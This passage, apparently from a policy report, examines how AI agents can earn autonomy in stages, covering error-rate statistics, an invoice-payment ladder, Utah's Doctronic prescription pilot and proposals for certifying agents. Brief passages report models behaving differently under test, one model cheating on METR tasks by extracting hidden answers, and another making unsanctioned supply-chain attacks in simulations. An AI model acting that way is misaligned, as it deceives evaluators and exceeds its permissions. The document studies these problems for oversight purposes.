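The cases have to be independent. If 250 invoices come from 25 suppliers, ten from each, an agent that misreads one supplier's layout may get all ten wrong. Kaur adjusts for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ here is the correlation within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 250 invoices count as about 132 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.2% to about 2.3%. The adjustment is approximate but better than ignoring the clusters.

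Results from the first window strictly describe the agent in the last only if the agent stays the same. The Digital Apprentice is designed to use past corrections to steer later outputs, so its agent does change, though probably for the better.

The mix of tasks also has to stay the same. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix puts no upper limit on the error rate on another unless there is a reason to link the two. An agent that handles every euro invoice correctly could still get every dollar invoice wrong. Similarly, if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results don't limit its error rate in real work.

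Finally, reviewers have to notice the errors. If they catch only 80%, 250 apparently clean cases support a bound of 1.5%.

Reviewing time grows quickly because the company has to repeat the test for each task and may have to repeat it for each version. Suppose an agent has 12 tasks and checking a case takes two minutes. Reviewing 250 cases per task takes 100 hours, and reviewing 3,000 takes 1,200 hours. If the company repeats the test for four new versions a year, the stricter standard would take 4,800 hours a year, or roughly three full-time reviewers. Clerks would do some of this checking anyway while the agent was at a low tier, so not all of it is extra work. For rare tasks, the main obstacle is the wait for enough cases. If a task comes up five times a week, 3,000 cases take more than eleven years, and the company will have replaced the agent long before then.

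### How low should the error rate be?

The evidence an agent needs to work without routine review depends on the stakes, because a review is worthwhile only when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a wrongly paid small invoice costs a company €100 on average to correct, a review costs €1, and clerks catch 80% of errors. Routine review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 1.25%. Because clerks miss some errors, the company needs about 300 reviewed cases with no errors found to support the claim that the rate is that low.

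If a mistake in changing a supplier's bank details costs €20,000 and the other figures stay the same, the error rate would have to be below 0.00625%. Showing that would take about 60,000 error-free cases. Few companies change bank details that often, so a person should keep approving each change.

Kaur also uses the consequences of a wrong decision to calculate how much evidence a regulator needs. Suppose a regulator considers approving an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 cases without harm to approve the system. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs 9,204.

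### Losing autonomy without getting worse

An agent can also lose autonomy because its environment has changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent tested in a normal market. If the market becomes extremely volatile, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the agent's current conditions.

Shajari separates permission to take part in an action from independence in taking it. An agent with permission to take part in placing share orders can only propose them at autonomy level A1. With the same permission, it can place an order at A2 after a person approves, and at A3 it can place orders alone within set limits. (A0 is observation only, and A4 adds delegation to other agents.) Limits on value and on the use of real money are also separate, so the system can restrict an agent without stopping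 it completely. A single EQF-style level would be less precise because it would have to change all of these together.

The evaluation included 48 scenario tests of a trading setup with a simulated broker. In one scenario, the market entered conditions that the agent's evidence did not cover. The agent fell from A3 to A1, its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost the right to trade with real money. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the agent's earlier authority. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the same evidence left an agent at A3 with a $5,000 limit. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

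Automatic recovery is reasonable here because the agent had not changed and its old results applied again. It would be less reasonable after a rise in errors, which is why the Digital Apprentice requires a new test.

Demotion also has to apply to work already under way. If an agent queued an order under its old limits, the order should be subject to the new limits when it goes out. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. In the tests, the software rejected an order approved under an earlier version before it reached the simulated broker. The tests did not cover outside banks or brokers, which may have no way to check the version number.

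Shajari suggests that when the agent itself changes, the organisation can reduce the agent's authority until it passes new tests, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the original evidence explicitly covers that kind of change. Khan and K S instead demote an agent when replayed tests or results from live work show that it has got worse. Replaying old tasks before release would catch some problems with little effort, but waiting for results from live work is a poor policy where a single mistake is permanent.

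Some interruptions are much narrower than a demotion. The Kubernetes design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* has a circuit breaker that hands an incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals of permission, or a change that does not help. Making demotion too easy is also risky. Shajari points out that an attacker could supply misleading evidence of failure to keep an agent from working.

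The tests show that the software can reduce and restore authority as its rules require, but not that the rules are right for trading, because Shajari designed the framework, the software and the scenarios together, and nobody has validated them independently. Shajari also has patent applications pending on aspects of agent governance and authorisation. The study did not test an agent gaining more authority step by step, so promotion is untested in all three designs.

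### A four-tier ladder for paying invoices

Suppose the company receives 200 small invoices a week that fit its definition of the task. With the invented costs above, its ladder could look like this:

| Tier | What the agent does | What the clerk does | Evidence needed to move up | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Prepares each payment | Checks the draft and makes the payment | 60 correct drafts in a row | Nothing lower |
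| 2. Approval | Submits each payment | Approves it before any money leaves | 300 payments without an error, with clerks catching at least 80% of planted errors | More than 5 errors in 100 payments |
| 3. Full check | Pays alone | Checks every payment the next working day | Another 300 payments without an error, and 60 unclear test invoices all referred to the clerk | More than 1 error in 100 payments |
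| 4. Sample check | Pays alone | Checks a random 1 in 20, and anything the agent refers | Top tier | Any error in the sample |

A manager signs each promotion. The 60 drafts support an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, which is enough while a clerk still approves every payment. The 60 unclear invoices test whether the agent asks for help, which a long run of easy payments would not reveal. An agent that passed every test at the first attempt could reach tier 4 in under four weeks. A payment to the wrong account or a new underlying model would return it to tier 2 immediately.

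The sample at tier 4 is cheap but slow to reveal a problem. The clerk checks about ten payments a week, so if the error rate jumped to 5%, the clerk would take two weeks on average to find the first error. By then the agent would have made about 20 wrong payments, costing around €2,000. Checking twice as many payments a week would halve the average delay for another €10 a week, which seems worthwhile, at least in the first months.

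Some of the EQF's wording still works in this ladder:

| EQF wording, in paraphrase | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Level 1: works under direct supervision in a structured setting | Survives as tiers 1 and 2, but the company must say who checks what, and when |
| Level 2: works with some autonomy | Replaced by a list of permitted actions and the €500 limit |
| Level 3: takes responsibility for completing tasks | The agent completes the task; a named manager answers for it |
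| Level 3: adapts to circumstances when solving problems | Replaced by an instruction to stop and ask |
| Level 4: manages own work within guidelines in a mostly predictable setting | Survives almost unchanged as tier 4 |
| Level 4: supervises others' routine work | Dropped, since paying invoices does not require it |

The biggest change is to the wording about adapting to circumstances. Adapting is a strength in an employee, but an invoice agent that worked around a mismatched order number could pay a fraudulent bill. The company would also have to write the last two columns of the table of levels itself, because the EQF doesn't cover how many correct payments justify a promotion or which mistake should reverse it.

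## What happened when deployed agents were given autonomy in stages?

Utah has tried something close to the invoice ladder with real patients. An AI agent from the startup Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions, under a plan that begins with a doctor approving every renewal and ends with a doctor checking a sample. About seven months in, the agent was still at the first stage. The pilot is therefore useful evidence about how to start such a ladder, but provides little about what happens when an agent moves to later stages.

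### Permission for one task

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test an AI product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although it is titled a draft, all parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. The permission covers one company, one product and one task, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time. The service went live in December, and Deseret News (2026) reported the state's announcement on 6 January.

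Utah could suspend only its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against the prescription network Surescripts. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and lab tests, and whether the drug is still working. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor's review.

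The agreement lists 192 drugs. The state has since removed two, the heart rhythm drug flecainide and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The remaining 190 still vary a great deal in how much harm a mistake could cause. They include vitamin E and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-authored the study, and it involved diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from renewing old prescriptions. The study was a reasonable basis for starting a closely supervised trial, but not an unsupervised one.

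### From checking everything to checking a sample

The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
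| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Published accounts differ on how the 250 cases are counted. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's article, describes a doctor reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas the agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions overall, but now each group of medicines advances separately after its own 250. The office must approve the move to phase two in either case.

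The change is a clear improvement. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions spread over 192 drugs would have averaged 1.3 per drug, and successful vitamin renewals could have helped the software gain autonomy with blood thinners. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups advance. But a group can still mix easy and difficult drugs. Aspirin and apixaban are in the same class, so the software could in principle gain autonomy with one mostly because of its record with the other.

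Sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but under the signed agreement, doctors review every case in phase two and sampling begins only in phase three. In an April 2026 letter, the state also describes sampling as part of phase three, and the office's list of contract changes does not include moving it to phase two. Unless a later amendment says otherwise, the agreement is the more reliable source.

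The difference matters because sampling misses many errors. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Reviewing every case afterwards would find all 10 if the doctors recognised the mistakes, but some patients might already have taken the medicine.

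The weakest part of the design is that Doctronic's agreement, as signed, specifies what Doctronic has to measure but sets no figure it has to reach. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric rate of agreement with the clinicians checking it, and that it can't advance if it misses a benchmark. Without a set rate, the state has to decide whether 91% agreement is good enough after it has seen the result.

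One of the measures, the share of requests approved, could also encourage the wrong behaviour. The share might rise because the software has become better at recognising safe renewals, or merely because it has become less careful. The office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to doctors, but a benchmark for this share seems to give companies a reason to do so.

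The agreement has no rule, such as a maximum error rate, for returning the software to an earlier phase. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and can cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The state can also amend the terms, as it did when it removed the two drugs. The agreement does not require a new test when Doctronic updates its software, even though the company plans to keep improving it during the pilot.

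### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the ones that needed more information. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software had recommended it.

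For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| What the software did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information, but the second agreed with the software | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor was satisfied | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
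| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor thought this was overly cautious | 9 |

The unnecessary referrals are the less serious kind of mistake. These patients got an appointment with a human doctor, according to the state's data sheet, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but the existing results would then come from a more cautious version of the software than the one in use.

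The two requests in 100 that satisfied neither doctor are more important. They may not be errors, since the recent blood test a doctor wants may turn out to be normal. But in phase one the doctor can ask for the test before the patient gets the drug, whereas in phase two the prescription would already have gone to the pharmacy.

The 97% figure favors the software because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have supported only about 86% of the software's recommendations. The 91% figure is fairer, though it depends on a single doctor's opinion.

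All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. The sample was small. Even 250 renewals without an error would only support an error rate below about 1.2%, and these results included some disagreement.

A larger sample would not solve another problem. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a fainting spell, the doctor might approve the renewal and be counted as agreeing with the software. Under the pilot agreement, reviewers are also supposed to assess how accurately the software takes a patient's history, but the published percentages don't separate this assessment from the final decision or show what happened to the patients afterwards.

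After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where the software and doctors disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

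The office has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. The review should be more informative than another five months of the same figures, especially if the reviewers interview patients directly instead of relying on the software's notes.

### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the pilot only after it had started. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

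The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They promised to involve the board more and to share data on how often doctors agreed with the software. The board is advisory, so it could not stop the pilot on its own.

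The reply is convincing about phase one, because suspending the pilot would do little to protect patients if a doctor checks each renewal properly. It is much less convincing about the later phases, which worried the board most. Officials wrote that the software would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to a later phase, but did not define that phrase.

Much of the dispute is about whether renewing a prescription is an administrative task or a medical decision. Doctronic's proposal describes routine renewals as lower-risk and notes that clinicians often grant them without any contact with the patient. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), which supported the board, replied that renewals often require individual judgement, such as when lab work is overdue or a new drug has been added. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, urging it to press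 for strong safeguards.

Both sides may be right, since a task can need judgement and still get very little of it in a busy clinic. It would be useful to compare patients who renew through Doctronic with similar patients who renew in the usual way. The software might look better in that comparison than it does beside a doctor who examines each case for a pilot. Delay can also harm patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed, and about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and the pilot has not yet been shown to reduce either.

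The board did gain some influence through a working group that now meets the AI office regularly and comments on proposed pilots before approval.

### Expansion in October 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months into the partnership, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and continuing requires a decision by the state. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), an overview dated 9 October, still included Doctronic among the state's pilots. It is unclear whether any of its medicine groups has since reached phase two.

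Meanwhile, Utah approved more agents. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots: Nolla Health's for acne treatment, August AI's for prescription refills, and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy care plans. Legion Health already had a pilot for renewing psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce designed that pilot, too, to begin with close checks of the first 250 requests.

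Nolla's pilot goes furthest because its software can diagnose a patient and issue a first prescription, whereas Doctronic's can only renew prescriptions a doctor has already written. Nolla's pilot also has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state limited it to mild acne and approved medicines for the skin. The agent therefore has a harder task than Doctronic's but probably lower stakes, since the wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than the wrong dose of a blood thinner. This fits the state's rule that it is less willing to test an AI when the potential harm is greater and harder to undo.

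The three new agents start under supervision and get no credit for Doctronic's record, as should happen when each task has its own autonomy levels. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. The state has also signed agreements with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), and outside evaluators approved by the AI office will vet future proposals.

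This is better preparation than Doctronic's pilot had. Still, the state was expanding the program based on results from a phase in which doctors approved every prescription. Those results can show that the supervised stage is workable, but not that it is safe to reduce supervision.

### Trust without a test

Pavelle also told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of the service is "off the charts". Patients evidently find it convenient, but they can't easily tell whether it missed a drug interaction. Users can come to trust an agent even if no one has established that it is competent.

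Anthropic's study of Claude Code shows this on a much larger scale. Experienced users ran the agent with full auto-approval about twice as often as new users. They changed a setting when they felt comfortable and didn't need a regulator or manager to authorise it.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from approving every command to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This may be sensible, since a programmer who knows the project can often spot a bad approach sooner that way.

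But the figures describe the users more than the agent's competence. Experienced users are more likely than beginners to let the agent run unsupervised, even when both are using the same model. They may have learned which tasks to give it, or they may be tired of approval prompts. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product before becoming experienced, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

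Auto-approval rates also do not show whether the work was correct. Nobody defined the task, set a limit on errors or checked a random sample of the results. The rise in interruptions could mean either that users were more alert or that the agent was making more mistakes on harder work. Users who grant permission out of habit can badly misjudge the risks, as did the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.

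A user who has watched an agent fix 200 bugs in one program has better grounds for trusting it there than someone who has only read its benchmark scores. A supervisor makes a similar ad hoc decision when leaving a trainee alone with a patient. The problem arises when a company treats thousands of these private decisions as proof that the agent is ready for everyone.

Healthcare organisations appear to be more cautious than programmers. A 2026 study based on 20 interviews found that healthcare systems described as "agentic" are rarely allowed to act alone. The sample is too small to establish how common unsupervised agents are, but the finding suggests that the label is a poor guide to how much autonomy a system has in use. A hospital can buy an agent that can complete a task and still have a clinician approve each step.

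### Can staged autonomy be run in practice?

In the first stage of its prescription-renewal pilot, Utah defined a narrow task, excluded the most dangerous drugs, kept a doctor in charge of each renewal and collected monthly reports. It also tightened the rule for moving the software to the next stage while the pilot was running, which would have been much harder if the software had already been renewing prescriptions alone. The slow start may reflect discipline, but low demand or the larger number of required cases could also explain it.

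Neither Utah's published results nor Anthropic's data show an agent receiving more autonomy because it passed a predefined test, and then performing as well as the test predicted. There is no good example of a demotion either. Removing two drugs from a list shows that Utah can narrow an agent's permissions, but not that it would notice in time if the agent's performance declined.

The pressure to promote the software will also grow. In phase one, a doctor still has to review every renewal, so the software can save only part of the doctor's time. Most of the savings Doctronic hopes for depend on reaching the later phases, so it has a strong reason to want promotion. In the first five months, the company's own doctors supplied the evidence for promotion.

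## Who could certify an agent's competence?

Universities have an interest in the result when they examine their own students, as did the doctors who reviewed Doctronic's software. But the EQF subjects university exams to outside checks. Few such checks exist for AI agents. Several organisations test AI models, but they mostly look for dangerous capabilities or weak company controls. Nobody appears to certify agents for ordinary jobs such as paying invoices.

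### The checks behind an EQF level

For an engineering degree at EQF level 6, the university is the competent authority. Under the Council of the European Union's principles, its assessment should be valid and reliable, which roughly means that exams test the right things and give consistent results, and it should measure students against agreed, transparent standards. The university should also combine self-assessment with external review, and somebody should regularly review the external reviewers.

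National authorities then justify the level in their referencing report, which includes comments from at least two international experts. The country's quality assurance bodies must also confirm that the report fits their arrangements, and the country should publish the report within six months of completing it.

These rules are not binding, and countries may exempt general education from the quality principles. But an employer who doubts a foreign diploma can find out who examined the holder and why the country put the degree at level 6. A company buying an invoice agent would find much less:

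| Behind an EQF level | Nearest equivalent for AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A competent authority that assesses the learner | No general one; a Utah state office approves some health agents, one task at a time |
| Agreed, transparent standards | Many benchmarks, but few standards for particular jobs |
| Valid and reliable assessment | Tests mainly of general or dangerous capabilities |
| External review of the assessor | Early standards for evaluators, and promised audits of company controls |
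| A referencing report with comments from international experts | Nothing comparable |

The lack of standards may be the hardest gap to fill. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A company cannot learn from a benchmark score how many wrong payments to accept, or whether the agent stayed within its limits during the test.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that certification also check whether an agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that people can review. Each certificate would cover one task, so permission to compare products would not include permission to buy them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. Both ideas are sensible, but somebody still has to set the pass mark for each job,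 and the second proposal leaves that choice to the engineers who apply it.

### A certificate for autonomy

Feng and colleagues have designed a certificate that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To have an invoice agent certified at level 4, where the user approves consequential actions, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at level 4 and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting.

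The outside body then runs its own private tests. If the agent always asks before it pays, the developer gets the certificate. Otherwise, the developer has to change the agent or the case and submit again. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue the certificates. They compare this to the company Cloudflare, which issues security certificates to websites that meet basic requirements. An autonomy certificate does not show that an agent is good at its job, just as a website's security certificate does not show that the shop behind it is honest. An agent that asked for approval before every payment but got half the amounts wrong could still qualify for level 4, so a company using it would need separate evidence of its competence.

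The certificate covers a particular model with its prompts and tools in a particular environment. A developer who gives the agent a tool for editing databases, or moves it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, has to renew the certificate. Renewal could be quicker for minor changes. A diploma normally lasts for life, and the EQF's data fields make an expiry date optional. This is reasonable for people, who usually lose skills gradually, but a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight.

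Renewal in this scheme seems to depend on the developer reporting the change. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a proposal for clinical AI, would also require reviews at fixed intervals and let someone outside the team that runs the system, such as an ethics committee, trigger a review. This seems worth adding, because a team that depends on an agent has little reason to ask for its suspension.

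Nobody has worked out how to withdraw a certificate in practice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a third-party audit that would give an agent a "professional license", which a platform would keep checking against the agent's live performance. But the paper acknowledges that there is no formal protocol for issuing, renewing or revoking the licence, or for what the agent may do during a suspension. If a certificate lapsed halfway through a payroll run, stopping the agent immediately could leave half the staff unpaid.

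### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The examiner chooses a pass mark, and the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting what the agent proposes, as at level 4. In later rounds the user does more, until the agent passes. The examiner then uses a log of the user's involvement to assign the level.

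Suppose an agent gets 84 of 100 invoices right alone, 88 with an approver, and 93 when it can consult a clerk. The agent is at level 3 if T is 90%, but at level 5 if T is 80%. Its level therefore depends heavily on T, and the proposal does not include a rule for choosing T. The level also depends on the clerk, since an experienced accountant would probably help the agent get more invoices right than a new recruit would.

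Even with a well-chosen T, the test measures how much help an agent needs, which is different from how much autonomy it should have. If T were 95%, an agent that gets 96% of cases right alone would be at level 5 whether it was renaming photographs or changing suppliers' bank details. The result is more useful as a minimum for human involvement. A company should provide at least as much as the agent needed to pass, and more if the stakes are high.

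The method can also take a lot of time and labor. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work at a software company, has 175 tasks. Five rounds would take 875 attempts, 700 of them with a user on standby. Feng and colleagues suggest saving time by starting at the level where the examiner expects the agent to pass, or by having another AI play the user. An AI user would require less human labor, but the examiner would have to show that it helps the agent about as much as a real clerk would.

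### What today's examiners look for

Developers examine their own models before release and publish the results in "system cards". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's cards, covers sabotage, deception and whether the model behaves differently in tests. Findings on these topics matter to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised, but they do not show how often the agent would pay an invoice correctly.

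METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, mainly to judge whether the model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophic loss of control (METR, 2026). As part of the evaluation, METR estimated the length of software tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

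An employer might care more about the cheating than the hours, because an agent that games a test may also make unfinished work look finished. But METR was not testing whether the model could do a particular company's work, and it would need different tests for that.

METR also acknowledges limits to its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. This didn't change METR's conclusions, but METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and free usage. Developers were partners in 12 of the 15 model evaluations listed there. The other three covered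 the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

Some of METR's other work is closer to the EQF's combination of self-assessment and external review. METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's own report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about the risks of using AI inside their companies. METR staff also helped write AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators (METR, 2025). The standard is a first step towards checking the evaluators themselves, although evaluators helped write it.

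Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it has less need to please developers, although it works with them to test models before release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. In September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that victims rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence about whether an agent stays within its permissions, which matters for ordinary jobs as well.

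The AI Security Institute has been wary of certifying anything. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute wrote this before February 2025, and methods have improved since. It was also discussing safety in general, and certifying that an agent can pay small invoices is a much narrower claim that is probably easier to support.

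AI companies plan to add more examiners. In September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and oversight by an independent board committee. In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

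The auditors' role is not entirely clear. Under the accord they assess whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to monitoring "model safety". A hospital or an accounts department could not learn from either task whether an agent is good at its work.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to check that the developer is complying or to investigate risks on a European scale, and it can fine developers that break the rules. But these powers concern models and their developers, and the Commission does not use them to decide whether an agent built on a model is ready to work alone in a given office.

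Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this certifies a company's process for governing its systems, and that checking whether one system kept to its mandate is a separate engagement. For that check, an auditor could look for payments above €500 or to unknown suppliers, which is closer to an exam for the job than anything the frontier evaluators do.

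### Licensing clinical AI

Some health policy researchers want AI to be licensed much as doctors are. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. That system is poorly suited to a language model that can discuss almost any illness.

Under their proposal, as described by Harvard's health law centre, CHLPI, a licensing authority would set the model's scope of practice and minimum performance thresholds. The model would then practise under supervision in an accredited clinical setting, followed by measures such as regular retesting. The University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Penn LDI, adds that the authority could suspend or revoke the licence and would keep a public database of disciplined models.

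This would supply several of the missing elements: an authority, a standard, a supervised trial and a way to withdraw permission. Its weakness is that the developer would get a licence for the base model, but two hospitals could give that model different instructions and tools, and one of the resulting agents might be much safer than the other. Licensing the finished product for a list of tasks would be slower but more informative.

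According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter think licensing is especially important for clinical systems that plan and act without supervision. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* excerpts an editorial from the journal that published the original proposal. The editorial calls the proposal a "clever thought experiment" but questions who would be responsible and whether regulators have the expertise.

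AI systems could be allowed to practise medicine before there is anyone to examine their competence. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill before Congress when Bressman and colleagues wrote, would let AI systems prescribe medicines without a human signature. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US states, defines "fully autonomous" AI as systems with authority to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision of each case. A legal category like this is useful only if someone can establish which systems belong in it.

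### Singapore leaves testing to the user

Singapore has concentrated on the organisations that use agents. IMDA, the government authority for digital media and communications, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May. As FutureCIO summarises it, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide where a person must approve its actions, test it, and be open with its users. According to Baker McKenzie, the update added case studies and covers agents bought from other companies.

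A legal guide on Mondaq includes task accuracy among the things organisations should test before deployment. The framework therefore comes closer than most frontier evaluations to testing whether an agent is fit for a job. But the organisation that wants to use the agent also judges the results, and two companies could test the same agent in different ways. Shared methods would help, and SmartCitiesWorld reported at the launch that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents.

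### Is an outside examiner worth the trouble?

Conflicts of interest are a good reason to have an outside examiner. A developer can charge more for an agent that needs less supervision, and a manager who has promised savings will not want to find that it needs more. An outside examiner can also choose to test tasks that a developer might leave out because its agent does them badly.

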